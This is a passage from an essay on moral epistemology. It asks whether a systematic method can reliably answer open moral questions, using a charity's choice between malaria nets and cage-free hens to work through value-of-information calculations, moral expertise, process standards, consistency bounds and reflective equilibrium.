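# Can a systematic method reliably answer open moral questions, and how would we know?

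## What it means to judge a way of answering moral questions

Moral epistemology is the study of whether anyone can know what is right and wrong, and how. Much of it concerns the justification of single beliefs, such as the belief that capital punishment is wrong. A more practical question is whether to trust a method for answering moral questions. People who have to act on hard moral questions often rely on a decision procedure, a committee or a settled habit of reflection, and then act on the answer. It is hard to tell whether they are right to do so, because there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to check the method against.

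Suppose a charitable fund has $10 million to divide between human poverty and farmed animals. Its staff agree about what the money would buy but disagree about how much a hen counts. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives figures for such a choice. Spending $100 on malaria nets buys about one extra year of healthy human life, and spending $100 on campaigns against battery cages moves about 3,800 hens into cage-free housing for about a year each. On these figures, the money should go to the hens if a cage-free year for one hen is worth more than 1/3,800 of a healthy human year, and to the nets otherwise.

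The fund could try to settle the philosophy first, but philosophers still disagree. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, which cover 1,785 philosophers questioned in 2020, 48% accepted or leaned towards the view that eating meat and other animal products is permissible, while 26% favoured vegetarianism and 18% veganism. Funders who have tried to work out their own position have found it slow. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, made it a major goal for 2017 to decide which moral outlooks it found most plausible and how to split money among them. A year later, it said it was still far from a finished framework. The organisation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, now divides its money among several outlooks. Its main reason, given in *Worldview Diversification*, is that probably nothing outside the competing outlooks can settle which of them is correct.

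Or the fund could adopt a way of deciding and ask whether it is any good. In 2026 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation in the effective altruism movement (which looks for the most beneficial uses of money and time), launched the *Cross-Cause Fund*, which works like this. Its researchers estimate how much good each of several charitable funds does with an extra dollar. They then score every fund under 14 "worldviews", each a set of commitments about how much animals and the far future count and how much risk to accept. They also give each worldview a credence, a number between 0 and 1 for how confident they are in it. Formulas then turn the scores and credences into an allocation. The Cross-Cause Fund's first distribution came to more than $700,000.

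A procedure like this still depends on moral assumptions. Somebody has to pick the 14 worldviews and the credences, and some of those choices greatly affect the result. The fund's staff confirmed, in reply to a reader's question, that any meaningful weight on effects more than 500 years away gives projects against global catastrophes a very large score, though spreading the decision over many worldviews dampens this. Rethink Priorities defends the model by saying it sees little reason to think that the rough weighing people do in their heads works better. That may well be so, but nobody has measured how often either method gets the right answer.

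An open moral question is one on which informed, careful people still disagree. Some moral disputes are really about facts, which could in principle settle them, but others persist even when people agree on the facts. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology*, two people can agree that executions deter nobody and still disagree about capital punishment, because one of them thinks it fits certain crimes whatever its consequences. The fund's problem involves both factual and moral questions. How much a hen suffers in a cage is a difficult question of fact, and how much relieving that suffering is worth compared with protecting a child from malaria is a moral question.

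A system of moral inquiry is any repeatable way of reaching moral answers, whether a formula, an institution or a habit. Its reliability is the share of questions of a given kind that it answers, or would answer, correctly. This share can vary from one kind of question to another. For example, a hospital committee that is nearly always right about patient confidentiality could be no better than chance on whether shrimp matter morally.

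Measuring reliability requires a way to tell which answers are right without relying on the system under test. MacAskill and colleagues explain the value of information with the example of an ice-cream seller who pays for weather forecasts. The seller can compare last month's forecasts with last month's rain, but the fund's staff have no comparable record of right answers to moral questions. If they grade the procedure by their own views about hens, they return to the disagreement that made them want a procedure.

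### Three readings of "correct"

Philosophers disagree about what makes a moral answer correct, and therefore about what a reliability score would measure. In the PhilPeople survey, 62% of respondents accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them, and 26% accepted or leaned towards anti-realism. About a thousand respondents answered a more detailed question, in which 21% accepted or leaned towards constructivism and 11% towards expressivism.

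Moral realists believe there is a fact about how much hens count morally, and that a system of inquiry's answer either matches this fact or doesn't. On this view, a system could be consistently wrong even if everyone who uses it is satisfied with it.

Constructivists tie moral truth to what people would endorse if they reasoned well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011) sets out the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's distinction between substantive and procedural realism. Substantive realism holds that a procedure is correct because it tracks moral truths that exist without it. Korsgaard's own view, "procedural realism", holds that moral questions have answers because there are correct procedures for reaching them. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Constructivism*, being the result of a suitable procedure "constitutes the correctness" of a moral judgement.

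On this view, the ideal procedure cannot be wrong, because the correct answers are whatever it produces, but real procedures still need checking. A committee with two hours and incomplete papers at best approximates the ideal procedure, and its reliability is the share of questions on which it reaches the answer the ideal one would. Constructivists also disagree about what the ideal procedure is. Some adapt Kant's test of whether everyone could act on the same principle, some ask what people would agree to under fair conditions, and some use reflective equilibrium, in which a person adjusts judgements about cases and general principles to each other until they fit. Staff who disagree about hens could easily disagree about which of these procedures to approximate.

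Expressivists hold that moral judgements express attitudes rather than describe anything. On this view, calling factory farming wrong expresses something closer to a desire or a plan than to a belief about the world. It is not obvious how an attitude could be mistaken. Gamester (2021), in *Fallibility without Facts*, builds an answer from a proposal by Simon Blackburn. Blackburn admires information, sensitivity, maturity, imagination and coherence in a thinker. He knows that other people form bad opinions when they are short of these qualities, and he has no grounds for exempting himself. So a person who thinks eating meat is wrong can make sense of being mistaken about it, because the opinion might not last if that person became better informed or more coherent. Very roughly, a correct judgement is one that would survive such improvement.

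Andy Egan, another philosopher, objected that this leaves an odd asymmetry. I can suppose that your opinion would survive every improvement and still be wrong, but I cannot suppose the same of mine. Gamester replies that when two reasonable outlooks differ fundamentally, there may be no determinate fact about which is correct. Whether or not this reply rescues expressivism, it makes reliability harder to measure, because a question without a determinate answer cannot count for or against a system. Constructivism risks the same problem if careful reflection can reach different conclusions depending on its starting point. How much moral weight a hen has could be such a question.

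About 5% of philosophers favour error theory, which holds that moral claims are attempts to describe moral facts, but that there are no such facts. If error theory is right, every moral claim a system makes is false.

On the other three views, a group can agree unanimously and still be wrong, so it makes sense to talk about reliability. The views differ over what would count as evidence of it. Expressivists and constructivists ask whether an answer holds up under fuller information and better reasoning. Realists also take that as a good sign, but they hold that an answer could fully pass this test and still be false.

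### Good questions and good answers

So far, the system has only had to answer questions it was given. But much of the practical value of moral inquiry comes from noticing that there is a question to answer. The psychologist James Rest divided ethical conduct into four steps: recognising that a situation raises a moral issue, judging what ought to happen, intending to do it, and doing it. *Chinese insurance agents in “bad barrels”*, which adopts Rest's scheme, explains that recognition comes first because nobody can solve a moral problem without knowing that it exists. *Learning ethical sensitivity through authentic legal experience* (2026) treats recognition as separate from judgement and a prerequisite for it.

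Rest was describing individuals, but institutions can be lopsided in the same way. MacAskill and colleagues observe that the typical foundation picks a field such as education or climate change, works hard to find the best projects within it, and spends very little on investigating whether another field matters more. Such a foundation might give excellent answers about school programmes but never consider the hens. A discussion group could have the opposite failing if it considered fish, insects and people born 500 years from now, but settled each case by a show of hands little better than chance.

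A system's design can also rule out an answer before anyone has considered it. Along with its fund, Rethink Priorities released Donor Compass, a quiz that turns a user's moral views into a suggested split of donations. One reader pointed out a gap in the quiz's four answers about animals. The lowest is that only humans matter. The next puts a shrimp's capacity for welfare, adjusted for the chance that it feels anything, at 0.1% of a human's. People who think the figure is above zero but far below 0.1% (weighting by number of neurons would give about one millionth) have no answer to choose. The staff replied that the quiz is a deliberate simplification and that its advanced mode accepts any weight. Both points seem fair, but someone with that view who takes the short quiz cannot get a result that fits it, however good the calculation is.

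Reliability is the share of the questions put to a system that it answers correctly, so it does not count failures to raise a question in the first place. A cautious institution could even improve its score by taking only easy cases. The ability to raise good questions therefore needs separate evidence, such as whether a system raised issues that its contemporaries overlooked but later took seriously.

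### How reliable is reliable enough?

The fund needs answers that are good enough, not certain. We can call an answer good enough if it is likely enough to be right, given the stakes, that acting on it is better than acting without it.

Suppose the fund's director is unsure which of two moral views is right. On view A animals count for little, and on view B they count for a lot. The director has a credence of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, and can pay for programme X, which helps people in poverty, or programme Y, which helps farmed animals. The last column of the table gives each programme's expected value, calculated by multiplying its value under each view by the credence in that view and adding the results.

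| | Value if A is right | Value if B is right | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 100 | 20 | 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 20 = 68 |
| Programme Y | 40 | 100 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 100 = 64 |

Without further inquiry, the director should choose X, at 68 units. Someone who knew for certain which view was right would choose X under A and Y under B, and get 100 units either way. Perfect moral knowledge is therefore worth 32 units.

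Suppose the director can commission an inquiry that gives the right answer 70% of the time, whichever view is right, and will act on the result. If A is right, the fund gets 100 units with probability 0.7 and 40 with probability 0.3, which averages 82. If B is right, it gets 100 with probability 0.7 and 20 with probability 0.3, which averages 76. Weighted by the credences, the average is 0.6 × 82 + 0.4 × 76 = 79.6 units, which is 11.6 more than choosing X straight away. If the good done rises in proportion to the money spent, the director could spend nearly 15% of the budget on the inquiry and still expect to do more good than without it.

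With reliability *r* in place of 70%, the same steps give an expected value of 32 + 68*r*. This equals 68, the value of ignoring the inquiry, when *r* is 36/68, or about 53%. Below that figure the verdict should not change the choice. Following a coin toss, for example, would bring in 66 units, two fewer than not tossing it. (An inquiry that the director knew to be wrong more than 53% of the time would become useful again, as a guide to what not to do.)

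The bar is this low because the choice was already close. The credence in B starts at 0.40, and the director should switch to Y once it passes 3/7, about 0.43. A verdict for B from an inquiry that is 70% reliable raises it to about 0.61.

MacAskill and colleagues work through a more lopsided case with the nets and the hens. The head of their imaginary foundation is 99% sure that cage-free housing has no value, and gives 1% credence to the view that a cage-free year for one hen is worth a hundredth of a healthy human year. A $10 million grant for nets buys 100,000 healthy years. The same grant for the hens is worth 3.8 million healthy years if the second view is right, but only 38,000 in expectation, so the nets are the better choice. The head of the foundation could first study the philosophical literature on animals. If the weight of opinion there is right 90% of the time, studying it is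 worth about $2.3 million. At 75% it is worth about $300,000, and at 70% it is worth nothing, because the grant would go to the nets whichever view the literature supported. By the same arithmetic, studying the literature is worth something only if the weight of opinion is right more than about 73% of the time.

So an inquiry that is right 70% of the time is well worth having in the first case and worthless in the second. One inequality covers both. A verdict for B is good enough to act on when

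*r* / (1 − *r*) > (credence in A × loss from choosing Y if A is right) / (credence in B × gain from choosing Y if B is right)

The right-hand side is 36/32 for the director and 99,000/37,000 for the foundation. No single level of reliability makes a moral method good enough, because a contrary verdict has to be more reliable the surer someone already is and the more they stand to lose by being talked out of their view.

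All these calculations assume a value for *r*. MacAskill and colleagues accept that the reliability of moral study is hard to assess, and suggest that people look at their own record: how long they have spent on such questions, how often they changed their minds, and how much better their decisions became. They also report the philosopher Christian Tarsney's objection that frequent changes of mind could be a sign of overconfidence. They partly agree, but reply that overconfidence, along with self-serving and conformist biases, also stops people from changing their minds when they should. That is probably true, but a record of changed views still doesn't measure accuracy. Someone who switched between A and B every January would change their mind often without becoming more likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues want to count only the changes that the evidence warranted, but identifying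 those requires the kind of check that is missing.

The sums also assume that units of value under view A and view B can be added on a single scale, which many philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* illustrates the difficulty with someone who could save five people by killing one. This person is torn between utilitarianism, on which the best act is the one that produces the most welfare, and a theory that absolutely forbids killing the innocent. To compute an expected value, they would have to know whether a net loss of four lives matters more under utilitarianism than breaking the ban does under the other theory. Neither theory provides a way to convert between the two scales, and at least one of the theories is false. Some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, think the problem can't be solved. Others look for a value that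 the views can share. In the foundation case, for example, MacAskill and colleagues hold the worth of a healthy human year fixed across views.

How reliable an inquiry must be depends a good deal on the exchange rate between the views. Suppose one unit under view B is worth only half a unit under view A, so the figures in the B column of the table become 10 and 50. The cut-off then rises from 53% to 69%, and the gain from the 70% reliable inquiry shrinks from 11.6 units to 0.4. A director who rejects all such comparisons could follow whichever view is more probable and disregard the other. The encyclopedia entry calls this rule "My Favorite Theory" and lists serious objections, including that it ignores a 49% chance of doing something terrible. Under this rule, a verdict for B should change the director's choice once the inquiry's reliability passes 60%. Rethink Priorities converts everything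 into human life-years and then combines its worldviews by several methods, because no single method is generally accepted. That seems a sensible hedge, though someone still has to choose the methods.

### Substitutes for an independent check

When people cannot check answers, they look for something else to check, such as who produced them. In a comment on Rethink Priorities' launch announcement, one reader called the work important but worried about the research team. By the reader's count, half of the team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, and none seemed to have a special interest in global health. If the count is right, it is a reason to suspect bias, but it does not show that the allocation was wrong, or in which direction.

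Philosophers have asked whether anyone can check a moral method before knowing the right answers, and whether a good fit among a person's judgements and principles is a sign of truth. Psychologists have used experiments and surveys to see whether people's moral judgements shift with things that ought to make no difference. Work on groups includes a theorem about majority voting and trials in which people deliberate together and researchers record what changes. Researchers have also given several ethics committees the same case and compared their decisions. Records from public commissions and health bodies include cases where members agreed on what to do but disagreed about why. Researchers can backtest a method by asking what answer it would have given to a question, such as slavery, on which opinion has since settled. Effective altruism and the charity evaluators close to it now have a track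 record. Researchers can also put the same moral question to an AI system thousands of times, changing one detail at a time, which would be impractical with a committee.

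## Can a moral method be checked before the right answers are known?

Anyone can check a thermometer by putting it in melting ice, where it should read 0°C. They can see that the ice is melting without a thermometer. A weather forecaster is almost as easy to check. If it rains on about 70 of the 100 days for which the forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain, those forecasts were good. Counting the rainy days takes no knowledge of meteorology.

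Suppose the director of the charitable fund wants to check its procedure for dividing money between malaria nets and hens. The director needs some way to tell which of the procedure's answers are right. If the director uses the procedure itself, it is guaranteed to pass. If the director uses a second method, such as their own judgement or a panel of philosophers, they need a reason to think that method is reliable. Checking the second method would also require knowing the right answers, so the reasoning is either circular or never ends.

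Checking a thermometer against melting ice also requires someone to trust their eyes, but people hardly ever disagree about whether ice is melting. The director has no comparable check that everyone at the fund would accept.

### Recognising a moral expert

Philosophers have mostly discussed this as a problem about people. We routinely defer to experts about physics or medicine, but deferring to someone about right and wrong seems odd. McGrath (2011), in *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism*, presents this as a difficulty for anyone who believes in moral truths, and says she is more concerned to show how formidable the puzzle is than to solve it. She gave an example on Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, in the episode *#13 Sarah McGrath*. A man knows as much about factory farming as his wife does and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but he becomes a vegetarian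 because she tells him it is wrong. Nobody would find it odd if he turned left at a junction because she has the better sense of direction.

If there are moral truths, some people are presumably better than others at finding them, and the rest of us should sometimes take their word for it. McGrath thinks the difficulty is in telling who the experts are, and she doesn't conclude from our reluctance to defer that there is nothing to be an expert about. Customers can find out which cobbler is best by wearing the shoes, without understanding shoemaking. There is no equivalent test for choosing between Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian. A listener can ask which of them sounds right, but that means using the judgement the listener hoped to improve. So, as Pierson and Gibert pointed out, people with poor moral judgement will tend to pick advisers who share their faults,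 whereas someone with a terrible sense of direction can still discover who has a good one.

*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* explains the oddness differently. It argues that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to somebody no better placed than yourself is strange in any subject. This would make the oddness less of a problem for the realist, but the fund's director would still have to work out whether a given adviser is better placed or only a peer.

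McGrath regards the contrast with forecasters as one of degree. In a later summary of her work, McGrath (2023) says only that judging other people's moral reliability "typically" requires substantive moral reasoning of one's own. She told Pierson and Gibert that there is some feedback, since unrest in a society, for example, is evidence that the society is unjust. Also, if you and I have often disagreed, and on reflection I have usually come round to your view, I have some reason to trust you the next time. Both kinds of evidence seem real but weak. Just reforms have set off riots too, and using my changes of mind as evidence of your reliability assumes that my present opinions are correct, when you may simply have been persuasive.

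In *Why Moral Expertise Needs Moral Theory*, Cholbi (2018) argues that a run of good verdicts is not enough to make someone a moral expert. On this account, moral experts must know considerably more about right and wrong than most people do, and other people must have good reason to trust their advice. Cholbi argues that both conditions require knowledge of the correct moral theory, or at least of something like a theory. If utilitarianism is correct, for instance, an expert must accept it and appeal to it when giving advice.

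The philosopher Dien Ho had argued the opposite, noting that quantum mechanics and general relativity are incompatible, yet nobody concludes that there are no expert physicists. Cholbi replies that physicists with rival theories can carry on because they agree about the observations. In ethics, the closest thing to an observation is a judgement about a case, such as whether a doctor may hasten a dying patient's death at the patient's request, and people often disagree about these judgements. They consult a moral expert partly to learn which judgements to make. Cholbi also imagines an adviser who believes that morality has no general principles and who judges each case separately. This adviser could be right every time but would struggle to give a layperson any reason to think so.

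Ho seems right about a lot of everyday disagreement, which people settle by appealing to judgements they already share. Cholbi replies that people look for an expert when those shared judgements no longer settle the question, which is a fair description of an open moral question. But if Cholbi is right, recognising an expert becomes harder still, because the director who wanted to know how much a hen counts must now find out which moral theory is correct to know whom to ask.

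### Marking the working

Even when nobody knows the right answers, it may be possible to assess how people reach theirs. Schaefer and Savulescu (2016), in *Procedural Moral Enhancement*, develop a process standard of this kind for judges, jurors, members of ethics committees and others who make moral decisions for a living. They want to avoid grading people by their verdicts because that would prejudge the questions these people are there to decide, and because someone would then have to check whether the grader was reliable.

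Adapting an early paper by the political philosopher John Rawls, Schaefer and Savulescu list six capacities: logical competence, a clear grasp of concepts, knowledge of the relevant facts, openness to changing one's mind, an empathetic understanding of other people's experiences, and avoidance of bias. They give a reason for thinking that each one makes moral judgment more reliable. Someone who wants a senator punished for taking bribes, for example, needs to be right that the senator took them, and people who are good at weighing evidence will make that kind of mistake less often. Schaefer and Savulescu accept that a person could have all six capacities and still be unreliable.

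Some of these standards do contain moral assumptions, most clearly the standard of freedom from bias. Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as taking account of factors that aren't relevant to the judgement, but moral disputes are often about which factors are relevant. One member of the fund's staff might say that discounting a hen's suffering because she is a hen is a bias like racism, while a colleague might say that species matters a great deal. Anyone who scored the two of them for freedom from bias would first have to decide whether species matters.

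Schaefer and Savulescu acknowledge the problem and reply that assuming some factor to be irrelevant still leaves the verdict open. They add that many of these assumptions, such as the irrelevance of race, are uncontroversial. They also offer a more neutral definition, on which people are biased only when they are swayed by something they themselves consider irrelevant. A convinced racist then counts as unbiased. Schaefer and Savulescu think such people are rare enough for this not to matter much in practice, but they admit that cases like favouring one's fellow citizens are harder. I suspect that most open moral questions are like these harder cases.

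The same difficulty affects empathy. Schaefer and Savulescu chose it over sympathy because sympathy includes a wish to relieve suffering, which would build in a moral view. But an assessor still has to decide whose experiences count. For example, a committee could be excellent at imagining what patients go through but never try to imagine what a laboratory mouse experiences.

Even so, a process standard usually requires weaker assumptions than a list of correct verdicts does. Getting the facts wrong, for example, is a fault on nearly any moral view. A more serious worry is that good reasoning from bad premises leads to bad conclusions. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps his friend Jim escape from slavery, although, on one reading, he believes he has stronger reasons to turn Jim in. A more logical Huck might have dismissed his friendship as a bias and handed Jim over.

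Schaefer and Savulescu answer that the other capacities would have the opposite effect. Huck might come to see that the factual claims used to defend slavery were false, and he might imagine more vividly what slavery would do to Jim. That seems plausible. They also argue that removing contradictions is an improvement unless people systematically correct them in the wrong direction, because it eliminates a set of opinions that could not all be true.

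Removing a contradiction makes someone's moral beliefs more accurate on average only if they do better than chance at choosing which belief to give up. Suppose Huck believes both that he ought to turn Jim in and that he ought not to. One of these beliefs is right. If he tosses a coin to decide which to keep, he no longer contradicts himself, but he is as likely to be entirely wrong as entirely right, so on average half his beliefs are still right.

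McGrath has a related complaint about Singer's criteria for moral expertise, which are sound logic, an understanding of moral concepts, knowledge of the main ethical theories, knowledge of the facts, and time to think. McGrath observes that undergraduates who paid attention in an introductory course would come close to meeting these criteria. Many philosophy professors meet them fully and still disagree about all kinds of moral questions, so some of the professors must be wrong.

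Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, is more optimistic. Most people put off some moral decisions until they are better prepared to make them. Someone deciding whether to become a vegetarian, for example, will often first read about farming, look for their own biases and talk to friends, because they expect their later self to be a better judge. Moral philosophers have done all of this, and they have also had longer to think, know the existing arguments, and have colleagues who object to their mistakes. Lohmar argues that if we trust our better-prepared future selves over our present ones, we should also think philosophers more reliable than the average person.

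This shows at most that preparation makes people *more* reliable. To conclude that it makes them experts, Lohmar assumes that the average person already does somewhat better than chance on moral questions, and acknowledges that the argument is not conclusive. The assumption is natural, and I doubt that many people could deliberate without it, but it can't serve as an independent check on the reliability of moral judgement because it is an assumption about that reliability. It is also least secure on the open questions. The fund's director in the earlier example needed an inquiry that was right more than 53% of the time, and Lohmar's argument doesn't show that any inquiry is.

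### Borrowing evidence from non-moral beliefs

Sinhababu (2022), in *The Reliable Route from Nonmoral Evidence to Moral Conclusions*, proposes a way to estimate reliability without assuming any moral answers. The "truth ratio" of a psychological process is the proportion of the beliefs it produces that are true. Sinhababu's method, truth-ratio induction, has three steps:

1. Sort beliefs by the process that produced them, such as eyesight, wishful thinking or an emotional reaction.
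2. Estimate the truth ratio of each process. One way is to check the non-moral beliefs that the same process produces. Another is to look for contradictions among its moral beliefs, since two contradictory beliefs can't both be true.
3. Move your confidence in each moral belief towards the truth ratio of the process behind it, allowing for any other evidence you have.

The allowance in the third step can make a big difference. Sinhababu imagines drawing a marble in dim light from an urn of 99 red marbles and one green one. Suppose your colour vision is right 90% of the time in that light, whichever colour the marble is. If the marble looks green, the chance that it is green is still only about 8%, because only one marble in 100 is green. In the same way, a fairly reliable process shouldn't overturn a moral belief for which you have much stronger evidence. But you would then need to know the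 truth ratio of the process that supplied that evidence.

Sinhababu uses two examples to defend judging a method in one subject by its record in others. Ed knows that wishful thinking has misled him about sport, investments and love. He has also paid to have his head frozen after death, in the hope that a future society will revive him. When his friends call this wishful thinking, he replies that wishful thinking has never yet been wrong about frozen heads. Ed is plainly making a mistake, and Galileo's critics could have made the reverse mistake by accepting that telescopes work on distant ships but not on Jupiter's moons. In 1676 Ole Rømer used telescope observations of one of those moons to estimate the speed of light to within 30% of the true figure, centuries before any spacecraft could confirm what telescopes showed.

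The method seems to work well on large numbers. People often place one million about halfway between a thousand and a billion on a line, though it should be very close to the thousand. Something similar happens when they value lives. In a study that Sinhababu cites, researchers asked three groups what they would pay to save seabirds from an oil spill. The typical answers were $80 for 2,000 birds, $78 for 20,000 and $88 for 200,000. If the same process produces both patterns, its errors on number lines are a reason to distrust it about birds, even if nobody knows what a bird is worth. By the same reasoning, the fund's staff should distrust any gut feeling about the 380 million hens that a $10 million grant could move out of cages for a year.

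Sinhababu also sketches a much more ambitious use of the method. People are good at introspecting on their own experiences, such as how loud a sound seems. Some philosophers think we can also learn by introspection that pleasure is good. If they are right, and every other source of basic moral belief turns out to be full of contradictions, the method leads to hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good in itself. Sinhababu offers this as an illustration and says the psychology behind it still needs testing.

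Sinhababu's weakest premise is that a process is about as reliable on moral questions as on the non-moral ones where we can check it. One problem is that it is unclear what counts as the same process. If disgust produces conflicting beliefs about sex, should we distrust disgust about sex, all disgust, or emotion in general? Sinhababu leaves this to future research, but the answer determines which moral beliefs we can still trust.

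Even when the process is clearly the same, its reliability may not carry over from one subject to another. Sinhababu gives a counterexample in a footnote. Some psychologists think that the process by which people correctly detect other human agents also leads them to believe in gods. If there are no gods, the process's accuracy about humans is a bad guide to its accuracy about gods. Sinhababu accepts that truth-ratio induction gives the wrong result here, and says that anyone who reasons from experience has to accept this risk. That is a reasonable defense of induction in general, but it is less reassuring in ethics, where such a failure could go unnoticed indefinitely because no later observation will reveal it.

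I find the argument about large numbers much more convincing than the one about pleasure, because with numbers the same distinctive error appears on both sides. I may well know by introspection that my own pleasure feels good, but I can't introspect that a hen's pleasure is worth spending money on. So the method looks more useful for finding moral intuitions to distrust than ones to rely on. The method also requires moral judgements to be beliefs that can be true or false, which some expressivists deny.

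### Perception is circular too

A blunter reply is that the demand for an independent check is unfair. Nobody can confirm that their eyesight is reliable without using their senses, or that their memory is reliable without relying on it. We trust both anyway, and it would be absurd to stop. On this view, moral judgement should not be held to a higher standard.

Tests of the senses rely on the senses, but they can still reveal mistakes. Someone who misjudges a step may fall, and someone who misremembers where they parked won't find the car there. Sight, touch and memory also work in different ways, so their agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence. Moral mistakes produce much less feedback. Someone who is wrong about what we owe hens could eat eggs for 80 years without anything happening to suggest it.

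The other reason is disagreement. Two people looking out of the same window rarely argue about whether it is raining, but philosophers who are well informed about meat still disagree about eating it, as the PhilPeople survey showed. Sinhababu adds that people have historically disagreed about slavery, punishment, the treatment of animals and even genocide. Some of these disputes were partly about facts, but that is only a partial excuse because, as Sinhababu notes, false beliefs about the mental abilities of women and ethnic minorities often arose to justify treating them as inferior.

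Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, reads McGrath as arguing that this should worry a person with controversial moral views "a fair amount", because such a person can't assume that their own moral judgement is more credible than other people's. Sherman disputes her conclusion. I think a person could resist it only by pointing to some advantage over their opponents, such as better information or less self-interest. Those are again process standards, with the strengths and weaknesses discussed earlier.

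The comparison with perception holds for much of ordinary morality. Cholbi remarks that very few people are unaware of the moral presumptions against deceiving or injuring others and in favour of keeping promises. Where agreement is that wide, I see no more reason to wait for an independent check than with eyesight. Open moral questions, by definition, lack that agreement. Sinhababu points out that seeing well in daylight is no reason to trust our eyes in the dark, and a good record on questions about promises may likewise be little reason to trust answers about hens.

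Sinhababu argues that if one process produces all religious beliefs, and those beliefs conflict widely, then even the doctrines on which religions agree are in doubt. Someone could likewise argue that disputes over open moral questions, such as those about hens, cast doubt on settled judgments, such as that cruelty is wrong. That argument depends on the same process producing both kinds of belief, which nobody has established.

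### The consistency bound

When a system's answers contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if we can't tell which. Contradictions therefore let us put an upper limit on the system's reliability without knowing any of the right answers.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no moral questions, each in two wordings that mean the same thing, and its verdict changes with the wording on 20 of the questions. If every question has one right answer, exactly one verdict in each of those 20 pairs is right. On the other 80 questions the two verdicts agree, so they are either both right or both wrong, and at best all 160 are right. The system therefore has at most 20 + 160 = 180 right verdicts out of 200, and its average accuracy over the two wordings cannot exceed 90%.

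If a fraction *f* of the verdicts flip, average accuracy is between *f*/2 and 1 − *f*/2, because every flipped pair contains one right answer and one wrong one.

| Share of questions on which the verdict flips | Highest possible average accuracy | Lowest possible average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 90% | 10% |
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |

The limit applies to accuracy averaged over the two wordings, so a system with a 20% flip rate could be right every time under one wording and 80% of the time under the other. The limit is also loose. A coin tossed afresh for each wording gives different answers on about half the questions, which puts its limit at 75%, although it is right only half the time. The imaginary foundation in the previous section needed an inquiry that was right more than about 73% of the time, so this limit would not rule out tossing a coin.

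A tighter estimate is possible if the system is equally accurate under both wordings and its errors under one are unrelated to its errors under the other. A 20% flip rate would then mean an accuracy of about 89% or about 11%. But a biased system tends to make the same mistake under both wordings, in which case its accuracy could be anywhere between those two figures.

The bound also applies to disagreement between people. No position on eating meat had more than about 48% support in the PhilPeople survey, so if only one position is correct, at most about 48% of the philosophers surveyed hold it. The same arithmetic applies to studies that have measured how often the moral verdicts of individuals, committees and AI systems change in this way.

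Checking that a method gives the same answer to two wordings of a question assumes that the question has a single right answer and that the wordings are equivalent. Some constructivists and expressivists would deny the first assumption for questions about hens. As for the second, "Is this wrong?" and "Is this permissible?" can safely be treated as equivalent once the answers to one are reversed. This is less safe for "May the doctor switch off the ventilator?" and "May the doctor let the patient die?", because some people see a moral difference between them. Deciding that two wordings ask the same question can itself take a moral judgement, so even this check isn't always free of moral assumptions.

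Perfect consistency doesn't show that a system's answers are right. If one fund always chooses the hens over the nets and another always chooses the nets, both are perfectly consistent, but they disagree every time, so their average accuracy is exactly 50%. Making a system more consistent can also make it less accurate. The system that was right every time under the first wording and 80% of the time under the second had a flip rate of 20% and an average accuracy of 90%. If its designers made it always answer as it does under the second wording, its flip rate would fall to zero, but its average accuracy would fall to 80%.

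### Inquiry valued for more than its answers

Everything so far assumes that a good moral inquiry is one that tends to produce right answers. *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (Loi, 2026), a paper about documenting the use of AI in ethics research, describes two traditions on which the answers alone can never show whether an inquiry was good. AI models drafted the paper under Loi's direction. On Loi's account, expressivists have no moral facts to compare the answers with, so they judge an inquiry by how people form, test and refine their commitments. The second tradition, which Loi traces from Socrates through Kierkegaard to Nietzsche, treats philosophy as partly self-examination. On this view, a conclusion copied from someone else can be worth less than the same conclusion reached through one's own thinking.

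Loi accepts that if ethics is a search for truth, a sound argument is sound wherever it came from, but objects that philosophers haven't settled whether ethics is a search for truth. Loi recommends keeping records of how ethical work was produced, so that each tradition can assess it on its own terms. Loi also allows that judging the output may be enough for simple applied questions with clear premises and valid inferences.

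The point about expressivism seems overstated. Gamester's account, for example, ties correctness closely to process but still lets expressivists call a moral judgement mistaken. The point about self-examination is harder to dismiss, because a person who lets a reliable adviser settle every question about how to live may well be missing something, even if the advice is always right. But the fund is spending money on others, and what happens to the child without a net and the hen in the cage depends on where that money goes, no matter how sincerely the staff reflected.

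## Reflective equilibrium: the standard method and the case against it

In his 1951 paper *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls asked whether there is a reasonable procedure for testing moral rules and settling conflicts of interest, and whether anyone can show by rational means that it is reasonable. He began by defining "competent judges", who have at least average intelligence, know ordinary facts, keep an open mind and can vividly imagine other people's interests. Schaefer and Savulescu later adapted these traits into their six capacities. To avoid circularity, Rawls left the judges' moral conclusions out of the definition.

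Rawls then looked for principles that would reproduce the judgements such people make under good conditions. He also wanted the principles to settle cases that had puzzled the judges, and sometimes to persuade people that a judgement was at fault when it clashed with a principle. This last idea became central in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). There he drew on the philosopher Nelson Goodman's account of logic, on which we amend a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule we won't amend. Rawls likewise allowed moral principles and moral judgements to be revised to fit each other. He called the state in which they fit together "reflective equilibrium".

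McPherson, in *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, calls reflective equilibrium the most influential methodology in contemporary ethics and argues that it doesn't deserve to be. Brun, Betz and Beisbart (2025), in *Reflective equilibrium*, take its popularity as a sign that it suits many philosophers' inclinations. McPherson explains its popularity less charitably, saying that philosophers like a respectable method that lets them carry on as before.

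### An example: distant strangers

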